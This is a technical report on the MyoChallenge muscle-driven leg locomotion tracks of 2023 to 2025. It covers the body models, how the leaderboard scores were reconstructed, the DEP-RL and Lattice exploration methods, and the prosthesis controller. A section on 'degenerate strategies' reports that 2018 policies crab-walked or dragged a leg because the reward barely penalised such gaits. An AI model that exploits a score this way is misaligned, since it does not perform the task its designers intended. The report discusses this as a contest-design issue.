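# The leg locomotion tracks of the MyoChallenge since 2023

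## What is the MyoChallenge, and what must a controller of its leg model do?

The MyoChallenge is a yearly competition at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in which teams write controllers for simulated human bodies moved by muscles. The first edition, in 2022, had two hand tasks: turning a die in the palm and rolling two Baoding balls (used in a Chinese finger exercise) around each other. In *MyoChallenge 2022*, Caggiano, Durandau and colleagues (2023) asked whether such a body could reach human dexterity and keep it when conditions change. Since 2023, the competition has had one track for the arm and hand and another for the legs. The leg tasks have been chase tag, walking over rough ground with a powered prosthetic leg, and a soccer penalty kick.

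The 2025 edition drew 69 teams and 562 submissions (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *MyoChallenge 2025*). The organisers have a scientific interest in simulation because it gives the state of every muscle at every instant, which is hard to measure in a person who is running or kicking. They also hope for uses in prosthetics and rehabilitation.

Every edition runs on MyoSuite, an open-source collection of muscle-driven body models and tasks. MyoSuite relies on MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes in small time steps how bodies move and what forces arise where they touch. Earlier NeurIPS contests in muscle control, from 2017 to 2019, used leg models with at most 22 muscles and ran on slower simulators such as OpenSim, a biomechanics program from Stanford. Caggiano and colleagues report that MyoSuite is 70 to 4,000 times faster than such simulators. The speed matters because learning methods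 need a lot of practice. The three best table-tennis teams of 2025 trained their controllers for 100 million to a billion steps.

### Reinforcement learning

Teams may submit any type of controller, but most leading entries use reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error against a numerical score. At each time step the controller receives an observation, a list of numbers that describes the body and its surroundings. The trained controller, called the policy, turns the observation into an action, which consists of one command per muscle. The simulator then advances the simulation by a fraction of a second and returns a reward. An episode is one trial, from reset to success, failure or time limit, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per episode. In the 2025 penalty kick the observation has 418 numbers, of which 290 are muscle activations and the rest cover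 joint angles and speeds, the feet, the ball, the goal and the goalkeeper.

Organisers rank finished policies by an outcome such as goals scored. Rewarding only goals is of little use early in training, because an untrained policy falls over long before it could score. Teams therefore write their own training rewards, which need not match the competition score, such as a reward for getting closer to the ball.

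### Muscles instead of motors

A typical robot joint has a motor that can turn it either way, but muscles can only pull, so bending and straightening a knee takes at least two of them, on opposite sides of the joint. If both contract together, the knee stiffens without moving.

The pull also depends on more than the command. Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Run challenge*, give the relation for the 2017 contest's model, which in words is:

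force = strength × (activation × length factor × speed factor + passive pull)

Activation is how strongly a muscle is switched on, from 0 to 1. The length and speed factors depend on the muscle's length and how fast it is changing, so the same activation can produce a strong pull in one posture and a weak pull in another. The passive term is the resistance of a muscle stretched past a certain length, which is present even at zero activation.

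Muscles also respond with a delay. A controller sets a muscle's excitation, the counterpart of the nerve signal, and activation follows gradually. *MyoSuite*, the paper that introduced the software, describes the result as third-order dynamics, in which the command changes the activation and hence the force, the force changes the joint's speed, and the speed changes its position. A motor that delivers torque immediately avoids the first of these lags. With muscles, a policy that waits until the foot is about to land before bracing the leg will brace it too late.

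The human body has about 600 muscles for about 300 joints. Several muscles act on the same joint, so many combinations of commands produce the same movement, and there is no obvious reason a learning method would settle on the one a person would use. Many muscles also cross more than one joint. The rectus femoris, at the front of the thigh, lifts the thigh and straightens the knee. To produce only one of these effects, a controller must cancel the other with a different muscle.

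### The MyoLeg model

MyoLeg is MyoSuite's model of the pelvis and both legs. It has 80 muscles, 40 on each side. Some anatomical muscles are split into parts that count separately, with three for the gluteus maximus and four for the adductor magnus. According to MyoSuite's *Models and Tasks*, the model closely follows the full-body gait model that Apoorva Rajagopal and colleagues published for OpenSim in 2016. *KINESIS* (2025), a study that trained MyoLeg to imitate recorded human walking, describes the upper body as a rigid volume with mass, so the legs have to balance a trunk that cannot bend. Massimo Sartori, one of the organisers, told the University of Twente in *UT researchers seek the digital brain* that it is hard even to make the model walk and turn without falling.

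Real tendons stretch and recoil, briefly storing energy, but tendons in MuJoCo are infinitely stiff, as Wang and colleagues note. This simplification saves a calculation, because muscle length follows directly from the joint angles. It particularly affects fast movements, since no policy can use elastic recoil from a tendon in a stride or a kick.

Sources disagree about how many degrees of freedom MyoLeg has, meaning how many independent numbers fix its posture. NeurIPS's *MyoChallenge 2023* (2023) gives 16, MyoSuite's model documentation gives 20 and Wang and colleagues give 28, though all three give 80 muscles. The knee probably accounts for much of the difference. A human knee slides and twists slightly as it bends. *UniExo* (2026), a study of exoskeleton control with the same model, explains that MyoLeg reproduces this motion with auxiliary coordinates calculated from the bending angle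 by polynomial formulas. The simulator tracks these coordinates, but no muscle can move them separately. Counts that include them are higher. *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic* (2026), which presents two other muscle-driven models, likewise counts fewer degrees of freedom than joints because some joints depend on others.

The figure of 28 looks like the full count of joint angles in the legs. The 2025 soccer model has 46 internal joint angles, 18 of them in the torso, which leaves 28 for the legs. The pelvis's position and orientation are listed separately. The figure of 20 fits a count of free movements only, with seven in each leg (three at the hip and one each at the knee, the ankle, the joint below the ankle and the toes) and six for a pelvis that can shift and turn. Both breakdowns are reconstructions, since neither source includes one. The 16 is harder to explain. Leaving out the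 toes and the joint below the ankle would reduce 20 to 16, but the NeurIPS abstract doesn't confirm this. By the count of free movements, a controller has 80 muscles to steer 14 joint angles, and it must keep the pelvis up without any actuator that acts on it from outside.

### Commands and effort

Neural networks often produce outputs centred on zero, while a muscle needs an excitation between 0 and 1. MyoSuite's *MyoChallenge-2024 Documentations* give the conversion for a command x between −1 and 1:

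excitation = 1 / (1 + exp(−5(x − 0.5)))

At x = −1 the exponent is 7.5 and the excitation is about 0.001. At x = 0 the exponent is 2.5 and the excitation is 1/13.2, or about 0.076. At x = 1 the exponent is −2.5 and the excitation is about 0.924, the highest this conversion allows. The excitation reaches 0.5 only when the command reaches 0.5, so a command of 0, the middle of the range, leaves a muscle almost relaxed. With a straight-line conversion, the same command would half-excite the muscle, and an untrained policy with outputs near zero would begin each episode with every muscle pulling against its opposite. Teams in 2024 could switch the conversion off and send values between 0 and 1 themselves.

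Effort is the competition's measure of muscle use. Wang and colleagues define it for 2025 as the mean of the squared activations over the n muscles:

effort = (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²) / n

Squaring the activations gives strong contractions disproportionate weight. If every muscle has an activation of 0.5, effort is 0.25. If half the muscles are fully on and the rest are off, the average activation is the same but effort doubles to 0.5. Biomechanics researchers had long used the sum of squared activations in a similar way, and the 2018 NeurIPS contest subtracted a small multiple of it from its reward.

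With activations between 0 and 1, the formula cannot give an effort above 1, but the 2025 results list an effort of 1.3174 for the winning penalty-kick entry in the deciding round. Either that figure was calculated differently or the activations left their stated range. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

### Two phases and a leaderboard

Teams train a policy on their own computers, using public versions of the task, and upload it to EvalAI, a web platform for AI competitions. EvalAI runs the policy automatically and posts the average result on a public leaderboard. In 2025, each final score was an average over 100 trials the team had not seen.

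Phase 1 has little or no variation in conditions. It lets newcomers try the task and serves as a qualifier. In 2025, a team needed a score above 10% to advance. Phase 2 varies the conditions, such as where the body starts, and decides the competition. Some settings of the scoring environment, which this report calls "hidden test conditions", are withheld throughout. MyoSuite warned the 2024 teams that the ranges of variation in the final evaluation might differ from those in the public test environment, and advised them to make their policies work over as wide a range as possible.

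According to the organisers' page for MyoChallenge (2023), the split is meant to calibrate the difficulty and avoid overfitting, which is when a policy suits the exact conditions of its training but fails in slightly different ones. That failure had been large in the 2022 hand tasks, where the winning Baoding-ball entry succeeded in every Phase 1 trial but in only 55% of Phase 2 trials.

The format goes back to the 2017 running contest, where an open stage led to a play-off on a different test course. The organisers did not know in advance whether their task would be too easy or too hard, and two rounds let them adjust the rules in between. They also limited the number of submissions, because a team that can query the test environment without limit can tune its controller to it. The 2023 MyoChallenge allowed each team five submissions a day, compared with three in total in the 2017 play-off,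 which gave teams more room to learn from the leaderboard.

### Scoring well without moving well

A score measures only part of what the organisers want, so a controller can score well under the rules without the skill the task was meant to test. Such behaviour is called a degenerate strategy.

In the 2018 contest, a model with a prosthetic leg had to walk or run at a requested speed and in a requested direction. In *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (Kidziński, Ong and colleagues, 2019), the winning team reports that policies trained from scratch often walked sideways like a crab, bumped along or dragged one leg, and that the reward barely distinguished between these gaits. Each time step earned 10 points minus the squared errors in velocity and 0.001 times the sum of squared muscle activations. Even with all 19 muscles at full activation, the effort penalty was only 0.019 points,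 so a crab walk at the right velocity lost almost no points. The team also found that models using these gaits tended to fall when the requested speed changed, so a test with changing speeds could penalise the gaits where the reward for steady walking did not.

The scope for such behaviour depends on the body, the goal and the ranking rule, all of which changed from one leg track to the next. The 2024 model, MyoOSL, is MyoLeg with one leg amputated above the knee and fitted with a simulated Open Source Leg, a powered prosthesis with its own controller. According to MyoSuite's *MyoChallenge-2025 Documentations*, the organisers added a jointed torso with 210 muscles to MyoLeg, which has 80 muscles, for the 2025 track.

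| Year | Model | Muscles | Task | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | MyoLeg | 80 | Chase or evade an opponent in a 12 × 12 m arena | Leaderboard lists points, score and time |
| 2024 | MyoOSL | 54, plus the powered prosthesis | Walk a 100 m track over increasingly difficult ground | Average distance travelled |
| 2025 | MyoLeg with MyoTorso | 290 | Walk up to a ball and score a penalty, with or without a goalkeeper | Share of trials that end in a goal |

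## How was the 2023 chase-tag task run, and how did the best entries play it?

In the 2023 leg task, MyoLeg had to chase or evade a single opponent in a 12-metre square arena. The organisers modelled the game on World Chase Tag, a competitive tag league, and described the track in their NeurIPS abstract as a test of agile locomotion.

Under World Chase Tag rules, one chaser has 20 seconds to tag one evader by hand. An evader who lasts the 20 seconds earns a point for the team, and the winner of each chase is the evader in the next. An athlete who steps out of bounds loses the chase. The simulation could copy only some of these rules. MyoLeg has no arms, so a tag has to be defined another way, most simply as a distance between the two players.

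The organisers' page for MyoChallenge 2023 describes the arena and the two roles, but not the tagging distance, the ground, how the opponent moves or which events end an episode early. It lists the results to five decimal places, which is precise enough to work out the probable time limit, the number of episodes and a scoring rule that fits the results.

Phase 1 ran from 13 July to 4 October 2023 and Phase 2 from 5 October to 6 November. Each team could submit up to five policies a day, for a maximum of 420 in Phase 1 and 165 in Phase 2. MyoSuite labels the Phase 1 version of chase tag "Easy" in its task list. EnvPool, a library that reimplements the tasks in C++, lists a Phase 1 version, a Phase 2 version and a third whose name ends in "P2eval" on its *MyoSuite* page. The name suggests that the organisers scored Phase 2 in a different version from the one the teams practised in. EnvPool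 also lists an extra version of the 2023 arm task, but none for the challenge tasks of other years.

### The leaderboards

The organisers published three averages for each of the top three teams in each phase. The last column below is calculated from the points.

| Phase | Team | Time (s) | Score | Points | Episodes won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GaitNet | 3.210 | 0.840 | 0.980 | 48 of 49 |
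| 1 | MSKBioDyn | 10.191 | 0.490 | 0.612 | 30 of 49 |
| 1 | Lattice | 12.614 | 0.369 | 0.490 | 24 of 49 |
| 2 | GaitNet | 11.067 | 0.666 | 0.636 | 63 of 99 |
| 2 | MSKBioDyn | 11.087 | 0.237 | 0.202 | 20 of 99 |
| 2 | CarbonSiliconAI | 13.562 | 0.173 | 0.091 | 9 of 99 |

GaitNet won both phases by a wide margin. The order of the other teams is less certain, because chance can affect the results over a few dozen episodes. In Phase 1, MSKBioDyn won six more episodes than Lattice. If the episodes are independent, that gap is only about 1.2 standard errors, so a rerun could easily have reversed the two. The gap between MSKBioDyn and CarbonSiliconAI in Phase 2 is about 2.2 standard errors, so their order is more certain.

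All three columns put the teams in the same order, so the leaderboard does not show which of them decided the ranking.

### Working the Phase 1 score backwards

All three Phase 1 scores fit one formula:

score = 1 − time / 20

GaitNet's published score of 0.83951 equals 1 − 3.20980/20. The same formula reproduces the scores of MSKBioDyn and Lattice to five decimal places. The 20 is almost certainly a time limit in seconds, since a chase in the real sport lasts 20 seconds. An instant catch would then score 1, a catch after 10 seconds would score 0.5, and a chase that ran out of time would score 0.

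The formula also indicates that Phase 1 consisted only of chases, because it deducts score for every extra second, whereas an evader does better by lasting longer. Sartori likewise told the University of Twente that the goal was to chase an opponent and that the fastest player would win.

The software seems to have averaged 49 episodes in Phase 1 and 99 in Phase 2, and recorded time in steps of 0.01 seconds. The Phase 1 points are fractions of 49. GaitNet's 0.97959 is 48/49, MSKBioDyn's 0.61224 is 30/49 and Lattice's 0.48980 is 24/49. The Phase 2 points are fractions of 99 in the same way. The mean times offer an independent check. Multiplied by 49, the Phase 1 means give totals of 157.28, 499.37 and 618.09 seconds. Multiplied by 99, the Phase 2 means give 1,095.63, 1,097.60 and 1,342.67 seconds. All six totals are whole hundredths of a second within rounding error, which would be very unlikely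 if the true counts were different.

Both numbers are one short of a round figure, perhaps because the organisers ran 50 and 100 episodes and the software left one out of the average. It probably didn't divide the results of all 50 episodes by 49. Two teams in the arm track scored exactly 1.00000 in Phase 1, and 50 successes divided by 49 would have given 1.02041.

### A formula for Phase 2

The Phase 1 formula fails in Phase 2. It would give GaitNet 0.447 instead of 0.666, and it would put MSKBioDyn almost level with GaitNet, because their mean times differ by only 0.02 seconds. The organisers' page gives no other formula, but a simple extension fits the numbers. Suppose that Phase 2 mixed the two roles and scored each by its own rule:

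score for a chase = 1 − time / 20

score for an evasion = time / 20

CarbonSiliconAI's result supports this. Its 99 episodes lasted 1,342.67 seconds in total. Suppose it lost every chase, and that each lost chase counted as 20 seconds and scored 0. Then all of its score came from evasions, and the number of chases is the only unknown:

score = (1342.67 − 20 × chases) / (20 × 99)

With 50 chases, the formula gives 0.17307, exactly the published score. It gives 0.18317 with 49 chases and 0.16296 with 51. Because the possible values lie about 0.01 apart and the score is published to five decimal places, the chance of an accidental match is roughly one in a thousand. The implied split of 50 chases and 49 evasions is also what one would expect if the software assigned the roles evenly or at random.

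This is still a reconstruction, but it explains how scores differ from points on the leaderboard. In Phase 1 every team's score is lower than its points, because a catch earns a full point but loses score for the time it took. In Phase 2 every team's score is higher than its points, because an evader caught after 10 seconds gets no point but still scores 0.5, and this partial credit outweighs the score lost to slow catches. The reconstruction also explains why mean time no longer separates the top two teams. A good player ends chases quickly and makes evasions last, and the two effects cancel in a single average.

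The result also suggests that the software entered 20 seconds for any failed chase, including those that ended in a fall. CarbonSiliconAI's 50 chases all counted as 20 seconds. The other explanation is that its model stayed on its feet for the full time in every one, which seems less likely for a body that is so hard to balance.

### Chasing and evading

If failed chases also counted as 20 seconds in Phase 1, subtracting them from each team's total time gives an average successful chase of 2.9 seconds for GaitNet (48 catches), 4.0 for MSKBioDyn (30) and 4.9 for Lattice (24). The teams therefore differed more in how often they caught the opponent than in how fast. MSKBioDyn's mean time of 10.2 seconds comes mostly from its 19 failures.

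A catch in 2.9 seconds is fast for a model that has to start moving and turn towards its target. Two points placed at random in a 12-metre square are on average 6.3 metres apart. Covering that distance in 2.9 seconds requires an average speed of about 2.2 metres per second, which is a slow run. People usually walk at about 1.4. Either GaitNet's model ran or the opponent tended to start closer than random placement would suggest. The tagging distance would also shorten the path by an unknown amount.

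Each team's Phase 2 time and score give two equations, one for the sum of its chase and evasion times and one for the difference. If every team had 50 chases and 49 evasions, as CarbonSiliconAI's figures imply, the equations give the following averages.

| Team | Mean chase (s, shorter is better) | Mean evasion (s, longer is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GaitNet | 7.8 | 14.4 |
| MSKBioDyn | 16.3 | 5.8 |
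| CarbonSiliconAI | 20.0 | 7.0 |

The estimates for GaitNet and MSKBioDyn assume an even division of roles, but five more or five fewer chases would change each team's average by less than a second.

GaitNet was better at both chasing and evading. CarbonSiliconAI seems never to have caught the opponent, but it evaded slightly longer than MSKBioDyn. If a point for evasion required lasting the full 20 seconds, as in the sport, CarbonSiliconAI's nine points came from nine complete evasions, and its other 40 attempts lasted about four seconds each. Those 40 could have ended with a tag, a fall or a step out of the arena, and the averages don't show which.

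The figures also limit how each team could have divided its points between the roles. GaitNet's chases lasted 388 seconds in total, so at most 19 of them can have been failures, which last 20 seconds each. If its catches were on average no faster than in Phase 1, it made at least 36 in 50 chases (72%). At most 27 of its 63 points then came from evasions, out of 49 attempts (55%). By the same reasoning, MSKBioDyn made at least 12 catches and completed at most eight evasions. Evasion was thus the harder role for both teams.

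A plausible reason is that a chaser can fail to close in at first and still win later, provided it stays upright, while an evader has to avoid every mistake for 20 seconds. The evader also cannot keep walking away in a straight line, because at two metres per second it would cross the closed arena in six seconds and then have to turn.

### The organisers' baseline, DEP-RL

The organisers gave teams an example controller for chase tag, trained with a method called DEP-RL. Schumacher and colleagues had developed DEP-RL before the competition to address a problem with exploration, which is how a learning policy tries actions it does not yet usually take.

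The usual approach adds a little random noise to each command separately, which works poorly when many muscles pull on the same joint because their random changes largely cancel out. Suppose one muscle bends a knee, another straightens it, and each gets a random activation between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of the net pull is then about 0.41 times the full strength of one muscle. If each muscle is split into 20 that are one-twentieth as strong, each with its own random activation, the knee is just as strong but the standard deviation falls to about 0.09 on the same scale. The leg then trembles instead of swinging, which gives the policy few movements to learn walking from. Muscles also respond with a delay, which smooths out rapid noise even further.

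Schumacher, Haeufle and colleagues (*DEP-RL*, 2022) suspected that ineffective exploration of this kind was a main reason reinforcement learning had done poorly on large muscle models. They confirmed in artificial examples that common types of noise are inadequate when a body has many more actuators than joints. They instead used differential extrinsic plasticity (DEP), which comes from research on self-organisation, or how order arises without a plan.

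DEP is a second controller that works alongside the policy during training. *MSK-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of control methods for muscle-driven bodies, describes its core as a matrix that links the body's sensors to its muscles. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. DEP reads the body's feedback about its own posture and movement.
2. It multiplies these readings by the matrix to get a command for each muscle.
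3. It compares recent commands with how quickly the feedback is changing.
4. It adjusts the matrix according to which commands and changes occurred together, and starts again.

This loop can amplify a movement that started by chance. If a leg begins to swing forward as certain muscles tighten, DEP strengthens the link between that swing and those muscles, and the swing can grow. Muscles that act together in the body come to receive related commands, so their effects add up. The loop has no goal and uses no reward. Researchers use it to move the body through many different postures, which gives reinforcement learning more useful experience to learn from. Schumacher and colleagues report that it reaches these postures within seconds of simulated interaction. According to *MSK-Bench*, the training software adds the DEP patterns to the policy's own commands, which also reduces the tendency of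 opposing muscles to stiffen a joint by contracting together.

Schumacher and colleagues tested the method on several simulated arms, a running ostrich, and human models that ran and hopped. It needed less training and gave more robust control than existing methods in every task they tried. Those experiments did not use MyoLeg, but MyoSuite later adapted the controller to it and provides a pretrained version for walking. That version was trained with a reward for steady forward speed, no sideways drift and regular hip movement. A policy trained this way learns to balance and step, but its training doesn't reward turning towards or away from a moving target.

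Teams could not simply retrain the chase-tag baseline. deprl's *Configuration files*, part of the manual for the DEP-RL software, includes the baseline's training settings but notes that the rewards are not provided. A team could copy the learning method but had to write its own reward, and the two roles of Phase 2 make that harder. A reward for getting closer to the opponent trains a policy to chase, but its sign has to change for evasion. A single policy therefore needs some indication of its current role. Otherwise, a team has to train two policies and switch between them.

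Anyone can use the software, so any of the leading teams might have started from DEP-RL or its walking controller. The leaderboard lists only team names and averages, and it has no score for the baseline.

### Two teams and the methods that share their names

The winners had a chance to explain their strategies at a workshop in New Orleans on 16 December 2023. The programme of MyoChallenge's *MyoSymposium @ Neurips'23* (2023) set aside 25 minutes for the organisers' summary and the winning teams, and the talks were recorded on video. The organisers' page names the winners but does not describe their controllers. Two of the team names match methods published before the contest opened, but this is weak evidence of what the teams submitted, and the published work only partly fits the chase-tag results.

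*Generative GaitNet* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2022) trained a set of neural networks to control a simulated human body with 304 muscles. The networks take as input a description of the body, such as its proportions, bone deformities and weak muscles, and of the desired gait, such as its stride and cadence. Together these inputs have 618 dimensions. The networks produce steps that suit the given body and gait, and a physics engine calculates the resulting motion. A single pretrained system can therefore show how a healthy person walks and how the gait changes when a particular muscle is weak.

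In a follow-up, *Bidirectional GaitNet*, Park, Park and colleagues (2023) added the reverse prediction, from gait to physical condition. They first trained a model to predict gait from physical condition, using data from an existing gait simulator. They then used this model as the second half of a variational autoencoder, a network whose first half compresses data into a few numbers and whose second half reconstructs the data from them. The first half therefore had to learn to estimate physical condition from gait.

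A controller that can vary stride and cadence on request would be a good start for chase tag, since it could speed up in a chase without relearning to walk. But its networks would need retraining for MyoLeg, which has far fewer muscles, and it would still need a way to decide where to go. Team GaitNet also competed in the arm track, where it came first in Phase 1 with a perfect score and second in Phase 2. A generator of human gaits cannot pick up objects, so the team must have had another method for the arm, which it might have used for the legs as well.

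**Lattice.** *Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced a method called Lattice, which addresses the same exploration problem as DEP-RL without a second controller. A policy network calculates its commands in layers. The last hidden layer holds a list of internal values, h, and a matrix of learned weights, W, turns these into muscle commands. Lattice adds noise to the internal values before that last step:

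commands = W × (h + noise) = W × h + W × noise

The noise now passes through the same weights as the policy's decisions. Suppose an internal value feeds two knee-straightening muscles, with weights 0.9 and 0.8, and one knee-bending muscle, with weight −0.7. A random change of 0.5 in that value changes the three commands by 0.45, 0.40 and −0.35. Both straightening muscles tighten while the bending muscle relaxes, so the knee moves. Separate noise on each muscle would rarely produce that combination. As the policy learns which muscles work together, its exploration follows the same groupings.

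If the noise follows a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, the random part of the commands is also normal, with covariance W Σ Wᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The learning algorithm can therefore calculate how likely each action was, which many methods need for their updates. This lets Lattice work with both on-policy algorithms, which learn only from actions the current policy chose, and off-policy algorithms, which can also learn from actions chosen by something else. Exploration with an auxiliary controller, as in DEP-RL, works only with off-policy algorithms. Lattice adds some computing time in training.

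In the published experiments, Lattice found policies with high rewards and low energy use in locomotion and muscle-control tasks. It did better than ordinary random exploration at reaching and handling objects, and used much less energy. Team Lattice's results were similar. The team won the arm track with the highest Phase 2 score (0.343) and the lowest effort among the top three (0.052). In the leg track, it caught the opponent in about half of the Phase 1 episodes and was not among the top three in Phase 2. The resemblance is suggestive, but the margin in the arm track was small, with 34 successful episodes to GaitNet's 30 and about 5% less effort.

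Even the names of MSKBioDyn and CarbonSiliconAI give no clue to their methods. CarbonSiliconAI also finished third in both phases of the arm track, so three of the four leading leg teams had strong entries for two very different bodies. MSKBioDyn appears only in the leg results. A poster by MyoChallenge (2025) lists it as a team from KAIST, a South Korean university, and as the winner of the 2024 leg track.

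## How was the 2024 prosthetic-leg task run, and how did the best entries walk?

In the 2024 leg task, a body with one natural leg and one powered prosthesis had to walk as far as it could along a 100-metre track, most of it uneven. The policy controlled only the muscles, and a separate controller drove the prosthesis. A real powered leg similarly runs its own software while its wearer learns to walk with it.

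In *MyoChallenge 2024*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) took real users of powered limbs as their model. These users come to treat the device as part of their body and adapt to unfamiliar ground, which the organisers considered beyond the AI systems of the time. According to the poster by Wang and colleagues, the organisers also had a practical motive, because testing prostheses on people is slow and expensive and earlier muscle-driven models offered little support for machines attached to the body.

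According to MyoSuite's *MyoChallenge 24* (2024), teams could practise with the models in July and August, then submit entries for scoring from September until the extended deadline of 17 November. The organisers scheduled the results for 10 December at NeurIPS.

### A body with 54 muscles and two motors

In MyoOSL, whose prosthesis simulates the Open Source Leg, the policy controls 54 muscles. If the natural leg keeps all 40 of its muscles, 14 remain on the amputated side. These can move the rest of the thigh at the hip, but none reaches the prosthetic knee or ankle. The rectus femoris, for example, can no longer straighten the knee and can at most lift the thigh.

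In their slides, Wang and colleagues count 15 degrees of freedom for the biological part of the body and four for the prosthesis. The prosthesis has two actuators, one at the knee and one at the ankle, so two of its four degrees of freedom have no actuator.

The prosthesis meets the body at the socket, the cup that holds the stump. The policy influences the prosthesis mostly through this connection. When the hip muscles swing the thigh forward, the prosthetic shin swings with it, and when the body leans over the prosthesis, the leg takes weight. The load and joint angle also determine what the prosthesis's own controller does next.

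### The prosthesis's own controller

The controller is a state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by set rules. MyoOSL's has four, which follow the course of a step:

1. In early stance, the foot has landed and the leg begins to carry weight.
2. In late stance, the body passes over the foot and the ankle pushes off.
3. In early swing, the foot leaves the ground and the knee bends so that the toes clear it.
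4. In late swing, the knee straightens again for the next landing.

Each state has a stiffness, a damping and a target angle for the knee, and another three values for the ankle. These are the parameters of impedance control, which makes a motorised joint behave like a spring with a damper. In its standard form the rule is:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − current angle) − damping × angular speed

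The first term pulls the joint towards its target, and pulls harder the further the joint is from it. The second resists movement in either direction. Because the controller doesn't force the joint into an exact position, the body's weight or a bump in the ground can still push it off target.

MyoSuite took the default parameters from an existing state machine. Neurobionics Lab's *Finite State Machine Controller* documents a walking controller with the same four states for the physical Open Source Leg. The table gives that controller's rounded values, from which the competition's defaults may have differed. Stiffness is in newton-metres per radian and damping in newton-metre-seconds per radian. Positive angles mean a bent knee or a foot tilted up towards the shin.

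| State | Knee stiffness | Knee damping | Knee target | Ankle stiffness | Ankle damping | Ankle target | Next state begins when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stance | 99.4 | 3.18 | 5° | 19.9 | 0 | −2° | load is above 25% of body weight and the ankle is past 6° |
| Late stance | 99.4 | 1.27 | 8° | 79.5 | 0.06 | −20° | load is below 15% |
| Early swing | 39.7 | 0.06 | 60° | 7.9 | 0 | 25° | the knee is past 50° and its speed is below a threshold |
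| Late swing | 15.9 | 3.82 | 5° | 7.9 | 0 | 15° | load is above 40% or the knee is below 30° |

For example, if the foot has just landed with the knee bent by 15° and bending further at one radian (57°) per second, the knee is 10° (0.1745 radians) past its early-stance target of 5°. The spring term is 99.4 × (−0.1745) = −17.3 newton-metres and the damping term is −3.18 × 1 = −3.2, so together they push the knee towards straight with 20.5 newton-metres. In early swing the target is 60°, so the same angle and speed produce a torque of 39.7 × 0.785 − 0.06 × 1 = 31.1 newton-metres that bends the knee further.

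The early-stance spring is too weak to hold up an adult on its own. If a 75 kg person with a thigh and shin each 0.4 metres long stands only on the prosthesis, with the hip directly above the ankle and the knee bent by 15°, the knee joint lies about 5 centimetres in front of the line along which the weight acts. The weight then bends the knee with about 38 newton-metres, and the spring resists with only 17. The knee gives way unless the hip muscles pull the thigh backwards, which straightens the knee as long as the foot stays planted. A policy for this body therefore has to stabilise the prosthetic knee from the hip, as people with above-knee prostheses learn to do.

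When the prosthesis switches from early to late stance with the ankle at 6°, the torque pushing the toes down jumps from 2.8 to 36 newton-metres, because late stance uses a stiffer spring and a target angle of −20°. This replaces the push-off of a calf muscle. The switch happens once the shin has tilted far enough over the foot, so the policy can time the push-off only by controlling how the body moves forward.

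In late swing, the damper offsets much of the spring's torque. When the knee is at 55° and straightening at two radians per second, the spring applies 13.9 newton-metres towards straight and the damper opposes it with 7.6. The shin therefore comes forward without slamming into full extension.

### Where the cycle can go wrong

The controller's states form a closed loop, and in Neurobionics Lab's version each state has only one successor. This suits steady walking on level ground, the gait for which the lab roughly tuned its values, but it handles stumbles badly. Suppose the toes hit a raised edge in early swing and the foot comes down with the knee at 30°. Whatever the load on the leg, the controller stays in early swing until the knee passes 50°, and until then it bends the knee towards 60° with about 21 newton-metres of torque. The body's weight bends the knee further. By the time the controller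 has gone through late swing and returned to early stance, the leg has folded.

The load thresholds also need care. Neurobionics Lab's sample code sets them as fractions of body weight, which it takes to be 98 newtons, the weight of 10 kg. Late stance ends when the load drops below 15% of that, or 14.7 newtons, when the foot is almost off the ground. For a 75 kg person, 15% would be 110 newtons, and the knee would start to bend while the leg still carried some weight. A threshold that is too low delays the swing and makes the toes more likely to catch, while one that is too high can make the knee bend when the leg still has to support the body.

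These failures are deduced from the controller's rules, not observed in the 2024 entries, but they suggest where a gait is fragile. They would matter least on the flat opening stretch, where the steps are alike, and most on stairs and rough ground, where the foot often lands earlier or later than the gait is timed for.

### What the policy could and could not observe

The observations in MyoSuite's list come to 375 numbers. Muscles account for 216 of them, since each of the 54 has an activation, a length, a speed and a force. The remaining 159 describe the rest of the body and the ground:

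- The policy received 21 joint positions and 21 joint speeds, none of them from the prosthesis. The number is higher than the 15 degrees of freedom in the slides, probably because it includes the coordinates that follow automatically from the angle of the natural knee.
- It received the orientation of the torso, the position and velocity of the centre of mass, and the time.
- It received the ground's reaction force on the natural foot, but not on the prosthetic one.
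- It received the force between the socket and the stump in three directions.
- A code gave the type of terrain, which could be flat, hilly, rough or stairs.
- A height map gave the level of the ground at 100 points, in a 10 by 10 grid around the body.

The height map was a simple substitute for sight. Its grid was centred on the body, so only about half of it covered ground ahead of the model. The rest covered ground beside and behind the model, some of which still mattered for the trailing foot.

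To make the task realistic, MyoSuite did not give the policy the prosthesis's angles, speeds or torques, or the commands its controller issued. A person has no nerves in an artificial knee and feels its behaviour mainly as pressure in the socket, so the policy likewise received a reading of the force there. By MyoSuite's sign convention, a vertical force into the stump is negative, so the reading turns strongly negative when the prosthesis carries weight and changes as the leg lifts off.

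That signal reveals some changes of state better than others. In Neurobionics Lab's controller, the switch from late stance to early swing depends on load alone, so a policy could follow it closely. The switch within stance also depends on the ankle angle, and the switch within swing depends entirely on the knee. The organisers released the code of MyoOSL's state machine, so a team could have run a copy alongside its policy, but the copy would have lacked the angles it needed.

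A policy that reacts only to the present observation also cannot easily distinguish early swing from late swing. The socket carries almost no weight in either phase, but the prosthetic knee is bending in the first and straightening in the second. The thigh's angle and speed help to separate the two. A memory of recent steps would also help, because the time since the foot left the ground indicates roughly how far the swing has progressed.

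### Four sets of parameters

In MyoSuite, teams could not command the prosthesis directly but were expected to change its parameters. Before an episode, a team could load up to four sets of parameters into the state machine. During the episode, the team's controller could switch between these sets at any time, and each switch changed the torque from the next time step.

A full set can hold 44 numbers. Each of the four states has six values for stiffness, damping and target angle, and up to five thresholds for load and the angles and speeds of the knee and ankle. According to MyoSuite, not every state uses every value. Neurobionics Lab's controller uses 31 values, of which 24 set stiffness, damping and target angle and seven are thresholds. With four sets of that size, a team would have to choose 124 numbers as well as train a policy for the muscles.

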